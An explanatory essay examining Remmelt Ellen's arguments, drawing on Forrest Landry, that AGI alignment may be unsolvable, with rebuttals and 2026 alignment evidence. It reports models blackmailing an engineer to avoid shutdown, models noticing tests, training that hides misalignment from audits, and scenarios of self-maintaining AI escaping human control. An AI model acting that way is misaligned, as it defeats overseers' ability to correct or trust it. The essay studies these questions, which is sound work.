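# Remmelt Ellen's Case Against Assuming That AGI Alignment Can Be Solved

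## The 2022 post and its eight reasons

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can act competently across many domains, unlike a chess program or an image classifier, which handles only one. Alignment means making an AI's behaviour, and the effects of that behaviour, accord with what people value. Some researchers use the term to mean that an AI serves everyone's considered wishes. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI safety research projects, first asks only that the AI does not cause human extinction. Long-term AGI safety means that this condition holds for decades to centuries, in whatever modified form the AGI persists.

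Most people who take up technical work on alignment assume that a solution exists. That assumption is a prior, meaning the probability someone gives to a claim before weighing the specific evidence about it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who has written at length on the limits of AI control, complains that all research in the field rests on this assumption and that nobody has rigorously established it.

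On 24 December 2022 Ellen posted a list of eight reasons to stop presuming that AGI alignment can be solved. He also believes something much stronger, that no one can keep AGI safe over the long term. He takes that belief from his mentor Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, and wrote in 2023 that he had probed Landry's argument for a year and a half and found it sound. Arguing against the presumption only requires showing that the usual grounds for confidence are weak, while proving the stronger claim requires an impossibility result, a proof that nothing can meet a stated set of requirements all at once. Ellen's list argues against the presumption, and only its last item draws on the case for impossibility.

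### A reply to a friend

Ellen, who posts under his first name, is a coordinator of AI Safety Camp, a training programme whose participants learn by working together on a project. He writes on his profile page that he helped launch the first camp and now coordinates its projects on stopping or pausing AI development.

The list began as a private message. A friend in technical AI safety had sent Ellen the cruxes for a next career step, meaning the beliefs that would change the plan if they turned out to be false. The friend did not expect progress on AI to stop, and could not picture people coordinating to stop it without a world government and mass surveillance. This reasoning rested on an unstated premise that people can build an AGI that stays safe, or at least that they should resolve to, because AGI is coming anyway and there is almost nothing else to do.

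Those are two separate premises. The eight reasons directly address the first, that safe AGI is possible. But someone who tries to make AGI safe only because they think AGI is inevitable can accept all eight and keep working. Ellen answers that person in two companion lists. In one he argues that stopping the development of AGI is hard but doable, and in the other that humans can agree among themselves not to build AGI far more easily than they can coordinate with an AGI once it exists.

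He posted all three replies, lightly edited, on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of alignment, and on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. LessWrong's 2022 archive dates the lists to 24 December, the last under the title "List #3: Why not to assume on prior that AGI-alignment workarounds are available". The three lists make up most of a four-part series, *Why Not Try Build Safe AGI?*, which Ellen describes as copied from his one-on-ones with AI safety researchers. The first part, which LessWrong (2022) dates to 19 December, attacks mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand a neural network by analyzing its internal circuits.

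### The eight reasons

Ellen starts with engineering in general. He uses "engineering problem" to mean a combination of desiderata, properties that one thing must have together. He says that most of the combinations people can specify are impossible to realise. He gives no count or argument for this, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Requirements are easy to add, but each new one can conflict with any of the existing ones, and a single conflict makes the whole set impossible.

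Ellen's second reason is that survivorship bias gives engineers the impression that hard problems can usually be solved. He grants that engineers have general principles for picking problems they can solve, but much of their work looks like tinkering and failing, and most inventions seem to have come about that way. Other engineers later hear mostly about the problems that somebody solved, plus some that people have refused to abandon. People also like to remember the feats that turned out to be possible after all. Anyone who estimates from memory how often hard problems turn out to be solvable is therefore leaving out most of the failures.

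The third reason, "Outside the reference class", is a single question. Ellen asks whether we would presume that long-term AGI safety, of all problems, has a solution, given that it is among the most complex, intractable and dangerous engineering problems anyone could think of. In other words, whatever success rate engineers have had with bridges and aircraft comes from problems of a different kind.

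Ellen next considers what researchers choose to study. He says they typically specify a new threat model (an account of how an AI could come to do harm), jump to solving it, and then refute the solutions that prove unsound. Few stop after the first step to ask whether the dynamic they have described lies beyond any theoretical limit of control. Most of the statements he has read on whether alignment is possible are short and affirm that it is, without giving reasons. He asks which way we should expect researchers' beliefs to move, on average, if they now studied the question rigorously and with an open mind. He doesn't answer, but he clearly expects them to move towards doubt.

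Ellen calls this reason "portfolio diversification" as well as neglect. In a longer essay of June 2023, *The Control Problem*, he wrote that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had bet tens of millions of dollars on technical research that presupposes a solution. He suggested that it would be prudent to spend a few million on the hypothesis that there is no solution before spending hundreds of millions more on that bet. One can agree to this hedge without much changing one's prior on whether alignment can be solved. How far these four reasons should change that prior depends on the reasons against them.

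Ellen's first four reasons give grounds for doubt, and with the fifth he begins to challenge grounds for confidence. Researchers often voice the intuition that long-term safety is possible "in principle", and he asks under what principle. The question is fair because the phrase may mean only that neither logic nor physical law rules out a solution, in which case people might still never find one, or find it too late. That weaker claim gives little indication of whether to expect success, and any stronger claim needs an argument. Ellen returned to the question in *What do you mean with 'alignment is solvable in principle'?* (2025), where he reported that researchers typically claim solvability in principle in one confident sentence, sometimes with a loose analogy, such as that humans are generally intelligent and can align with other humans.

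In his sixth reason, Ellen writes that it is no comfort that a founder of the field still says he knows AGI safety to be possible. He gives the example of the mathematician David Hilbert, who declared "We must know. We will know!" thirty years into a programme to secure the foundations of mathematics, when Kurt Gödel had already found the theorem that wrecked it. Ellen names no founder of AI safety in the list, but in *The Control Problem* he quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2008 that a problem that seems impossible may seem less so after a year or five of study. In 2022 Yudkowsky listed difficulties that he thought researchers were not on course to solve in time, but he denied that he was calling anything impossible in principle.

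Those two remarks are fourteen years apart, and Ellen opens the seventh reason with a jab at the hope that "another 14 years" of trying might solve alignment. Researchers have spent decades, and in some cases millennia, on problems that had no solution. Ellen lists perpetual motion machines, three constructions from Greek geometry, formal systems of mathematics that are consistent, complete and decidable, a kind of perfectly reliable distributed data store, and a theory uniting general relativity with quantum mechanics. He says each effort continued until "some bright outsider" proved that the desired properties contradict one another.

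The eighth and last reason is that aligned AGI resembles a perpetual motion machine. Landry calls it a "Perpetual General Benefit Machine". As Ellen describes it, such a machine would have to operate forever, learn its own internal code, modify its own hardware by connecting new parts, and act autonomously on the outside world across many domains, based on what it has modelled internally. As its components and environment change, every interaction between them would have to stay in line with some measure of benefit to all humans, everywhere, for all time. Whether the resemblance to perpetual motion goes deeper than the name depends on Landry's own argument. But the specification is much stricter than Ellen needs. A proof that nobody can build a machine that benefits everyone forever would leave open whether somebody can build one that merely does not kill everyone. Ellen corrected for this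 in 2023, when he wrote that researchers should first find out whether AGI would eventually cause human extinction and only then worry about the preferences of all humans.

In a closing note, Ellen says he is "not writing up *conclusive* reasoning" for any of the eight items. He calls them basic, obvious reasons that might lead a reader to start questioning some core beliefs, and singles out the belief that "working on understanding neural networks is a way forward". This returns to the attack on interpretability that opens the series.

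Hardly anyone responded to the post. It has 4 points from reader votes on LessWrong and one comment, in which a reader asks what Ellen thinks of Yampolskiy, who had concluded that AI cannot be controlled or aligned. Nobody replied there, though Ellen knows the work well and wrote, with Karl von Wendt, the summary of Yampolskiy's paper that appeared as *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*. The copy on the EA Forum has no comments. Posts on related subjects drew much more attention on LessWrong. Its archive shows 128 points and 110 comments for "The case against AI alignment", posted the same morning, and 564 points for Katja Grace's "Let's think about slowing down AI", posted two days earlier. The eight reasons therefore went largely unexamined. The one remark that bears directly on the seventh, discussed below, came half a year later from a reader of *The Control Problem*.

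### The historical examples

Ellen's Hilbert story gets the order of events right but is a little unfair to Hilbert. Gödel first mentioned his incompleteness theorem in public on 7 September 1930, in a discussion at a conference in Königsberg. Hilbert gave his speech in the same city the next day, to a different gathering, and had almost certainly not heard the news, so he was not defying a refutation. The "thirty years" is correct if one counts from 1900, when Hilbert put the consistency of arithmetic on his famous list of open problems, though the developed programme dates from the 1920s. The words are indeed on his gravestone in Göttingen. The timing somewhat strengthens Ellen's point, because it shows that a programme's founder could be completely confident in it even after a disproof existed.

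Gödel's result is also narrower than Ellen's phrase about systems that are "consistent, complete and decidable". He showed that a consistent formal system with mechanically checkable axioms is incomplete if it contains enough arithmetic, meaning that there is some arithmetical statement it can neither prove nor refute. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved undecidability in 1936, when they showed that no mechanical procedure can tell in every case whether a statement follows from given axioms.

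The geometrical examples omit the condition that makes them impossible, which is that they must be done with only a compass and an unmarked straightedge in a finite number of steps. Squaring the circle means constructing a square equal in area to a given circle, doubling the cube means constructing the edge of a cube with twice the volume of a given one, and trisecting an angle means dividing any given angle into three equal parts. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that the cube and angle problems are impossible under this condition, and Ferdinand von Lindemann proved the same for the circle in 1882.

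These constructions share a piece of history with perpetual motion that suits Ellen's purpose better than anything he cites. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine solutions to any of the three problems, or any machine claimed to produce perpetual motion. The academicians had no proof of impossibility. Wantzel's came sixty-two years later, and Lindemann's more than a century later. They stopped presuming that a solution existed because they had seen a long record of failures and were tired of the correspondence, and they were right. However, geometers had worked on squaring the circle for some two thousand years, whereas people had worked on alignment for about two decades when Ellen wrote.

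Ellen inaccurately describes perpetual motion machines as machines that "both conserve and disperse energy". Every ordinary engine does both, since the total energy stays constant while friction turns some of it into waste heat. A perpetual motion machine is supposed to keep doing work forever without drawing on any supply of energy, which the laws of thermodynamics rule out. Because those laws rest on experiment, the impossibility of perpetual motion doesn't follow from definitions alone, as it does in the mathematical examples. In that respect, perpetual motion is a closer model for a claim about physical machinery.

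The data-store example, known as the CAP theorem, is sound. Eric Brewer conjectured it in 2000, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved it in 2002. In a database spread over several computers, one would like every read to return the latest write (consistency), every request to a working computer to get an answer (availability), and the system to keep running when the network between the computers breaks (partition tolerance). No system can guarantee all three, because during a break, a computer that cannot reach the others must either answer with data that may be out of date or give no answer.

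The physics example appears to be garbled. Ellen writes of uniting general relativity and quantum mechanics "into some local variable theory", as though this had been proved impossible. The nearest real result is Bell's theorem, which John Bell proved in 1964. It shows that no theory in which particles carry hidden properties and influences travel no faster than light can reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics. Later experiments supported quantum mechanics. The theorem does not involve general relativity, which is a theory of gravity. No theorem rules out uniting gravity with quantum mechanics, and physicists have serious candidates for a theory that does so. Ellen kept the mistake when he reworded the item for *The Control Problem*.

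The bright outsider who proves an impossibility result is mostly a legend. Gödel discovered incompleteness while seeking a consistency proof as part of Hilbert's programme. Brewer built large distributed systems, and Lynch was a leading theorist of them. Bell comes closest to being an outsider, since he worked on particle accelerators for a living and on quantum foundations on the side. If these cases are any guide, an impossibility proof for alignment would most likely come from someone trying to solve alignment. This somewhat weakens Ellen's complaint, in his fourth reason, that researchers jump straight to solutions.

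### Relaxed problems and workarounds

The reader who commented under *The Control Problem* wrote that every one of those unsolved problems was in fact well understood, and that people had either proved it impossible or solved it for relaxed cases. This is right except for the item on gravity, and often people have done both. Archimedes trisected the angle with a ruler that had two marks on it. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that arithmetic with addition but without multiplication is consistent, complete and decidable. Database engineers choose which guarantee to loosen. Some let the copies disagree briefly and reconcile them afterwards, and others let part of the system refuse requests until the network recovers. David Bohm had a working hidden-variable theory in 1952, twelve years before Bell's proof, but it let distant particles influence each other instantly. Perpetual motion is impossible,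 but a machine can run indefinitely if someone keeps supplying it with energy.

The commenter concluded from this that alignment researchers need to improve partial solutions far enough to see how to improve them further, or else show where improvement is impossible. They need to do this before anyone builds systems more powerful than people "can at least mostly align", but they do not need to solve the full problem now.

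Ellen answered "Yes". He said his essay called for more diverse research, and that the field would be healthier if people studied both what is possible in relaxed cases and what is categorically impossible under precise definitions. He did not dispute the reading of the history.

That concession matters because the post's title warns about workarounds. A workaround is a relaxed solution that gives people enough of what they needed, though not what they first asked for. Ellen's history shows that an exact specification can be impossible to meet even after centuries of effort. This is good support for his warning about long-term AGI safety, exactly specified, but poor support for the warning in the title, because in most of his cases people found a workaround, sometimes before the impossibility proof.

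Ellen's best answer would be that a workaround helps only when the requirement can be relaxed. A shopper can accept a web page that is two seconds out of date, but Ellen asks only for human survival, and no weaker version of that would be acceptable. He has already loosened this demand a little, since the safety condition he sets out in *The Control Problem* requires only a guarantee that the probability of extinction stays below some reasonable ceiling.

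If any part of the specification can be relaxed, it is the description of the machine. Landry's benefit machine runs forever, rewrites its own code and renews its own hardware without help, and a designer could give up any of these features. Ellen would say that the result is no longer AGI. He is right by the definition in his 2023 essay, where AGI is self-sufficient learning machinery, meaning artificial components that learn, and that maintain and replace themselves without humans. But an AI that depends on people for its upkeep could still be very capable, and someone choosing a career in AI safety need not care whether it counts as AGI. Making such an AI safe, and keeping it dependent on people, would be a workaround in the ordinary sense of the word. It would also require companies to stop short of building self-sufficient AI, and Ellen's first list is about whether they can be brought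 to do so.

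## The case for presuming that a solution exists

One reader defended the presumption that alignment is solvable in a comment on the first list in Ellen's series, which is about stopping AGI development. Nobody defended it under the list of eight reasons. The commenter gave three grounds for being more optimistic than Ellen and Landry. The first was a prior that most problems are solvable, with exceptions only where a theorem rules out a solution or the solution would break the laws of physics. By this standard, deciding in general whether a computer program will ever stop is unsolvable, and perpetual motion probably is too, but AGI alignment is solvable. The second was that alignment research was making progress and would have a fair chance of success if it had the resources that go into making AI more capable. The third was the time available, and the commenter put the probability of a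 working solution over 20 to 30 years at 60%.

Ellen replied that the commenter had given no reason to think that beneficial AGI is different from a perpetual motion machine, and linked to his eight reasons. He said the other two points also came without reasons. The commenter then conceded that they had no good arguments and said they had become more pessimistic.

The commenter gave up too early. Ellen had asserted a resemblance to perpetual motion without arguing for it there, and the rule about theorems and physical laws can be read in two ways. If it means that no prohibiting theorem or law exists, known or unknown, it only restates what "solvable in principle" means. If it means that nobody has found one, it is a real claim about the world but has exceptions, such as squaring the circle, which was impossible long before Lindemann proved it.

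The lack of a known impossibility proof is therefore evidence of solvability only to the extent that someone would have found a proof by now. Suppose a person starts with a 50% probability that the problem is impossible. If an impossible problem would have had a 90% chance of being proved impossible by now, the absence of a proof lowers that probability to 9%. If the chance was only 10%, the probability falls to 47%. Few people had looked for such a proof when Ellen wrote, so the second figure is probably closer. His complaint that researchers neglect the question seriously weakens the commenter's rule.

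### Counting solvable problems

Ellen's first reason, that most problems people can specify are impossible to solve, is true of some collections of problems and false of others. A toy example, which comes from neither Ellen nor his critics, makes this concrete. Imagine a design with 100 yes/no choices, and so 2^100 possible versions, or about 10^30. Each requirement picks three of the choices at random and rules out one of their eight combinations. A random version meets any one requirement with probability 7/8, so the expected number of versions that meet all of m requirements is

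2^100 × (7/8)^m

With 300 requirements, the average number of solutions is about 5 × 10^12. With 600, it is about 0.00002, so at most one such problem in 50,000 has any solution. Between 300 and 600, the average is misleading because a few problems with enormous numbers of solutions pull it up. Computer experiments suggest that at around 430 requirements about half of these problems have a solution, though the average is still roughly 150,000.

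When a designer has 100 choices, nearly all sampled problems with 300 requirements are solvable, but almost none with 600 are. With 200 choices, nearly all problems with 600 requirements are solvable again. Whether "most" specifiable problems appear solvable therefore depends on which ones are sampled. Nobody knows how many independent requirements alignment imposes or how many design choices are available to meet them, so a statement about "most" problems gives no usable probability that alignment is solvable.

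The same example applies to Ellen's point about survivorship bias. Engineers' experience comes mostly from easier problems, so Ellen is right that their record is weak evidence about alignment. But discarding an unrepresentative record leaves us not knowing how often problems can be solved, which is different from showing that they rarely can be.

His third reason, that alignment is not an ordinary engineering problem, is hard to reconcile with the first. If alignment is too unusual for engineers' success rate to apply, a failure rate taken from all specifiable problems is no better a guide. Ellen could answer that alignment is unusual because it is so demanding, which would put it towards the 600 end. That may be true, but complexity and danger don't show it by themselves, because a complex system can have many requirements and also a great many ways to meet them.

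An older defence of the presumption appeals to how much a claim of impossibility has to cover. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that people declare friendly AI impossible without studying the problem in technical detail. Yudkowsky says that such a declaration covers every approach anyone has thought of or ever will, and that a single counterexample would refute it. This is a good reason to demand a strong argument from Landry, but a weaker reason to expect a solution, since all 10^30 candidates usually fail in the toy problem with 600 requirements.

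*Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment* draws a more modest lesson from past cases where people thought something was impossible because they did not yet know how to do it. Avoiding this mistake requires either very solid knowledge of the domain or a flatter prior, one that spreads probability more evenly over how hard alignment might be. A flat prior counts against confident pessimism, and equally against confidently presuming that a solution exists.

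### A textbook from the future

Yudkowsky agrees with the commenter that alignment is possible, but disagrees about nearly everything else the commenter found reassuring. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to work on alignment. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of difficulties, he imagines getting a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple ideas that work robustly in practice. He thinks people with that book could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

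Yudkowsky's example of such an idea comes from machine learning. For decades, most neural networks used sigmoid functions, which are complicated and pass training signals poorly through many layers. Researchers later switched to the ReLU, a function that returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, and it worked much better. Yudkowsky expects people to face AGI with the alignment equivalent of sigmoids and to get only one try, because a serious mistake with an AI capable of killing everyone would leave nobody to learn from it. He thinks human science could overcome every difficulty he lists if it had a century and unlimited retries.

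The ReLU example shows that a simple solution can go unnoticed for decades, but it doesn't show that one exists for alignment, and Yudkowsky doesn't offer the textbook as an argument that it does. He also sets a different target from Ellen's. He would accept an AGI that performs one engineering task large enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AGI, with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment," he writes. Ellen asks for humans to survive for centuries alongside machinery that keeps changing. Someone could consistently think Yudkowsky's target is attainable and Ellen's is impossible, so Yudkowsky's confidence supports the presumption less than it first appears.

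Yudkowsky's belief that a solution is possible does not make him more comfortable with what AI companies are doing. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records an August 2026 debate in which he said he expected superalignment, the alignment of AI much smarter than people, to be beyond the reach of current human institutions. His opponent Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, raised a hand to signal strong disagreement.

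### Humans as an existence proof

The most concrete argument that alignment is solvable in principle is that nice general intelligences already exist. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky points out that a theorem ruling out friendly AI would have to cover every possible mind, including human beings, "some of whom are nice and wish they were nicer". So niceness, whatever it consists of, is physically possible in something that can reason across many domains.

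Critics on LessWrong have replied that humans are a poor example of alignment. Most people behave well under heavy constraints, but those who escape them tend to behave badly, as autocracies show. Even selfish people have had a reason to keep others alive, because they needed them to achieve almost anything, but a superintelligence could free itself from that need. One commenter added that human values seem stable only because humans are limited, and might not remain stable if people could rewrite their own minds.

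Some of these replies require more of alignment than Ellen does. Another commenter would prefer even Hitler as supreme ruler to a typical unaligned AGI, because humans would probably still exist. Human survival is all that Ellen's minimal definition of alignment requires. The points about dependence and self-modification are harder to dismiss because they concern the properties that separate AGI, in Ellen's sense, from a person.

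Remmelt Ellen included those properties in his definitions when he asked, in January 2025, what people mean by "solvable in principle". An AGI must consist of hard, standardised components, not organic ones, and must keep operating without needing humans or any related species. No human meets either condition. The existence proof therefore shows that general intelligence and concern for others can go together, which Ellen doesn't deny, but it doesn't refute his claim about self-sufficient machinery. He would still have to show that the difference in material and self-sufficiency has the consequences he fears.

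Ellen had collected two further analogies for the same post. One is that engineers have solved other problems that seemed impossible, but this argument is subject to survivorship bias. The other is that large language models already do much of what people want, so AGI could too. The post invited readers to state the case more carefully, but nobody did so on the EA Forum, where the only reply was Ellen's own comment with his definitions. The language-model analogy has since become the most important of the three because researchers can now test part of it.

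### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy writes that computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't in a class of unsolvable problems before investing in it, and that nobody has done so for AI control. In *I’m an AI expert*, a 2023 op-ed in The Hill, he placed the burden of proof on those who claim that the problem is solvable, and said that people should show that it can be solved before they try to build controlled AI.

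This oversimplifies how computer science works. Researchers have spent decades looking for faster ways to multiply large tables of numbers without first proving how much faster a method could be, and they usually show that a problem is solvable by solving it. If they had to wait for a proof of solvability before starting, they couldn't do the work that might produce one.

Yampolskiy doesn't have a general proof that AI is uncontrollable either. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) tabulates dozens of results and marks the uncontrollability of AI as proved only loosely, "under degenerate conditions". It concludes that the results based on the limits of deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security, which leaves open how far people can reduce the risk. In his 2022 paper, Yampolskiy claims to show that the control problem is unsolvable, but he analyses only what he considers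 the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves easier cases for later. He accepts that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable.

The burden of proof should depend on the decision. Someone funding alignment research needs only a reasonable chance that a solution exists and that the money helps to find it. With human survival at stake, a prior of 10% might be enough, and in the same op-ed Yampolskiy himself calls the case for a major AI safety effort very compelling. A company that builds AGI exposes everyone else to irreversible harm, so it should have strong evidence that its own system is safe. A general presumption that safe systems are possible is far from enough. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), the prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but says that companies would have to make their systems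 "millions of times safer" to match the risks society accepts from sources such as nuclear reactors.

The decision to research alignment and the decision to build AGI are hard to separate in practice. Landry argued, in notes that Ellen pasted into the thread under his first list, that believing there is even a small chance of aligned AGI motivates people so strongly that it overrides every other consideration. In his account, investors dream of huge returns, researchers want to be on the winning side, and both then find reasons to carry on. A commenter objected that people who want faster AI progress may simply have different goals, which isn't a failure of reasoning. But Landry's worry doesn't depend on anyone being irrational, because a presumption that justifies research can also reassure people who are deciding whether to build AGI.

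The usual counterargument, which appears in Yudkowsky's list, is that one company's restraint isn't enough when others can build the same thing a few years later. Those who propose stopping therefore share the burden of proof and must show that stopping can work, though this counterargument doesn't make a doubtful alignment method any safer.

### Which way beliefs should move

As part of the fourth reason, Ellen asks which way researchers' beliefs would move, on average, if they studied solvability rigorously. A coherent reasoner must expect no average change in their own belief. Suppose a researcher is 90% confident that alignment is solvable and sees a one-in-ten chance that a year of study would reduce this to 45%. Their confidence in the other 90% of cases must then average 95%, because 0.1 × 45% + 0.9 × 95% = 90%. If the researcher expects study to lower their confidence on average,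 they should lower it today.

An outsider can still expect someone else's belief to fall if they think that person is overconfident. Ellen evidently thinks this of researchers, and the short, unargued statements he has read are some evidence for it. But he expects the fall because he thinks they are overconfident, so it can't be a further reason to think so. His question works best as a prompt, because a reader who answers "down" learns something about their own prior.

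The commenter under the first list did become less confident that alignment can be solved, after a few messages and no rigorous study. Ellen, who began as a sceptic of Landry's claim, did too. Since then, several alignment researchers have become more optimistic. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, since AI progress has been smooth and no new model is likely to gain a decisive advantage. A month later, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

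These people changed their minds largely because of how language models turned out. Their shift is relevant to the commenter's second reason, that alignment is progressing, but it doesn't directly answer Ellen's question because they had not looked for limits to control.

### Alignment results in 2026

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, gave the clearest statement of the optimistic view in January 2026. He wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". His main evidence is automated auditing, in which one AI tries to lure a model into misbehaving and another judges the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored much better on alignment than the Claude 4 models released that May, and Opus 4.5 scored better still in November. Leike calls the measure very imperfect. Models sometimes notice that they are being tested,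 though he thinks this explains only a small part of the gain.

He also reports that the rate of agentic misalignment, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, had been essentially zero since Sonnet 4.5. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports, however, that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test. The model then almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

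Their experiments, mostly on older models, distinguish training that fixes a specific misbehaviour from training that has broader effects. When they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations like the test, its misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. The most efficient training material was a set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, which is quite unlike the test. Three million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model also scored better on a broader alignment assessment. Training on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, combined with stories about AIs behaving admirably, reduced blackmail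 from 65% to 19%.

This is better evidence for the presumption than any of the analogies Ellen collected, because it shows good behaviour carrying over to situations the training did not cover. However, Kutasov and colleagues also found that training directly on scenarios like the test reduced misbehaviour there without reducing it on separate automated audits. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

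All of these results concern models whose output people can still read and whose hardware people still maintain. Leike describes this as alignment "on easy mode" and says that aligning systems whose actions people cannot understand remains unsolved. His Anthropic colleague Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, but remained very worried about future ones. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models that become more aligned as they become more capable, but too slowly for the rising stakes. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, also from early 2026, describes the whole task as probably smaller than the Apollo programme, offers a guess that 10% to 20% of it is done, and concludes that the rest is unlikely to be finished in time.

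The evidence is strongest for AI that still depends on people, where Ellen's claim is weakest. It makes it more likely that people can keep a capable AI safe while that dependence lasts. Ellen warns against presuming this sort of workaround in the title of his list. The evidence provides very little information about machinery that maintains itself for centuries, since nobody has built any.

Leike's plan for the harder problem is to build an AI that matches humans at alignment research and is trustworthy enough to be left to do it. He argues that such an AI could work out how to align superintelligence if humans could. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, described a similar hope in November 2026. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and hopes that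 AIs will find the solution while AI is rapidly improving itself. Automated researchers could greatly speed up the search, but Leike's argument still depends on humans being able to solve the problem. If no solution exists, the most useful result these researchers could find is a proof of that, and they would need to find it before anyone builds superintelligence.

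## Forrest Landry's argument that long-term alignment is impossible

Forrest Landry is a philosopher who also works on governance and how communities make decisions. Ellen says that Landry spent years trying to give machines a deep ethics that would include humans, and stopped when he concluded that nobody could implement it. Ellen, once a sceptic of the impossibility claim, credits Landry with all the technical reasoning in *The Control Problem*. That essay is therefore a second-hand account of the argument, but a fairly readable one. Landry explains the argument in his own words in a March 2023 interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*. He says he is more pessimistic than Yudkowsky because he accepts Yudkowsky's reasons and has more of his own.

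### The comparison with perpetual motion

In his eighth reason, Ellen likens aligned AGI, which Landry calls a "Perpetual General Benefit Machine", to a perpetual motion machine. He develops the comparison in *Designing for perpetual control*, where he no longer requires that the machine benefit everyone, only that it never cause the end of something, such as all humans on Earth.

In both cases, he writes, builders install parts that work a certain way at the start and hope they will keep doing so. A perpetual motion machine loses energy to its surroundings and stops. A learning machine can draw power and keep running, but the world gradually changes it until it no longer runs as intended. Inventors tried to feed the lost energy back into their machines, and engineers can add mechanisms that push a learning machine back towards its intended behaviour, but Ellen thinks both efforts fail.

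But the two machines would have to fail for different reasons. Conservation of energy rules out every perpetual motion machine, and nobody has found a similar law against an AGI staying safe. Ellen also appeals to the second law of thermodynamics, by which disorder cannot decrease in an isolated system, but a machine with a power supply isn't isolated and can use energy to repair itself, as living bodies do. He says only that the two machines are alike "in some ways", and he treats the missing law as a possibility, saying that if someone derives a "control inequality" that is impossible to solve, other researchers should try to verify it.

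He also likens his perpetual learning machine to the Carnot engine, an ideal heat engine that nobody can build but that helps engineers think about real ones. Carnot's theory gives a figure for the maximum efficiency of any heat engine. An engine working between 500 and 300 kelvin, for example, can convert at most 40% of the heat it absorbs into work. An equally useful theory of control would give figures for the most control that a given machine can have and the least that human survival requires.

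Ellen also argues from time alone, asking whether the machinery would eventually end up in an unsafe state if only a tiny fraction of the ways it could change are safe. That depends on how the risk changes over time. At a constant 1% per century, the total risk approaches certainty, but it is about 5% after five centuries and 63% after a hundred. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every century, the total never exceeds 2%. To show that extinction is nearly certain within centuries, Landry has to establish that something pushes the machinery towards unsafe states and that nothing can counteract that push.

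### AGI and safety as Landry and Ellen use the terms

The argument is about self-sufficient learning machinery made of hard, standardised parts. Ellen says "machinery" because computers can exchange parts and code so freely that no stable boundary separates one AGI from several. A corporation or an economy would count as AGI if it automated its entire production chain, including the upkeep of its machines. In 2023 he classed GPT-4 as between narrow and general AI.

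On The Jim Rutt Show, Landry defined general AI more loosely, as AI that can respond in many domains, and called GPT-4 general in that sense. But he agreed that people could still stop such systems by turning off the electricity. He expects people to lose this ability over two or three generations, as competition drives companies and states to automate one task after another. Chip factories already keep people out of their clean rooms as far as possible, because people bring in dust and moisture. By the end of this process, Landry said, the machines could be a tenth as smart as humans and still maintain and reproduce themselves.

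In *Limits to Control* (2025), Ellen uses what he calls a minimum-threshold definition of safety, which requires the conditions that AI causes around it to stay within the range humans need to survive. This makes the conclusion stronger, since anything that fails this standard also fails every stricter one.

### The control loop and its limits

To stay safe, an AGI would have to keep its effects within that range. *The Control Problem* describes this as five steps that the AGI repeats indefinitely, and suggests limits at each one.

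1. **Detect** what is happening in the environment and in its own hardware. Sensors are local, noise blurs signals as they travel, and compressing the data loses some of it.
2. **Model** the environment. The world is more complex than any model that fits inside the machinery, and the AGI cannot model code that it will learn later from inputs it has not yet received.
3. **Simulate** how effects will spread. In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow until the forecast is useless. Some processes also have no shortcut, so a simulation may take longer than the real thing.
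4. **Compare** the predicted effects with reference values. The AGI must weigh very different effects against each other, and somebody has to decide which values to use. Ellen likens the weighing to the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit, which can take impractically long to solve exactly.
5. **Correct** the effects that would do harm. Measurement and computation take time, and motors and other actuators work locally, while the effects may be spread over the whole planet.

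Ellen presents nearly all of these limits as questions for academics, and some are less restrictive than they sound. For instance, a computer can quickly find a solution to the knapsack problem that is within 1% of the best. Still, hardly anyone would claim that an AGI could do any of the five steps perfectly.

He adds that the losses compound from step to step. If each step independently handled 95% of the dangerous effects, the whole loop would handle about 77%. At 99.9% per step, it would handle 99.5%. Imperfection alone therefore proves little. Ellen accepts this, writing that all control is incomplete and that the question is whether more control is possible than necessary.

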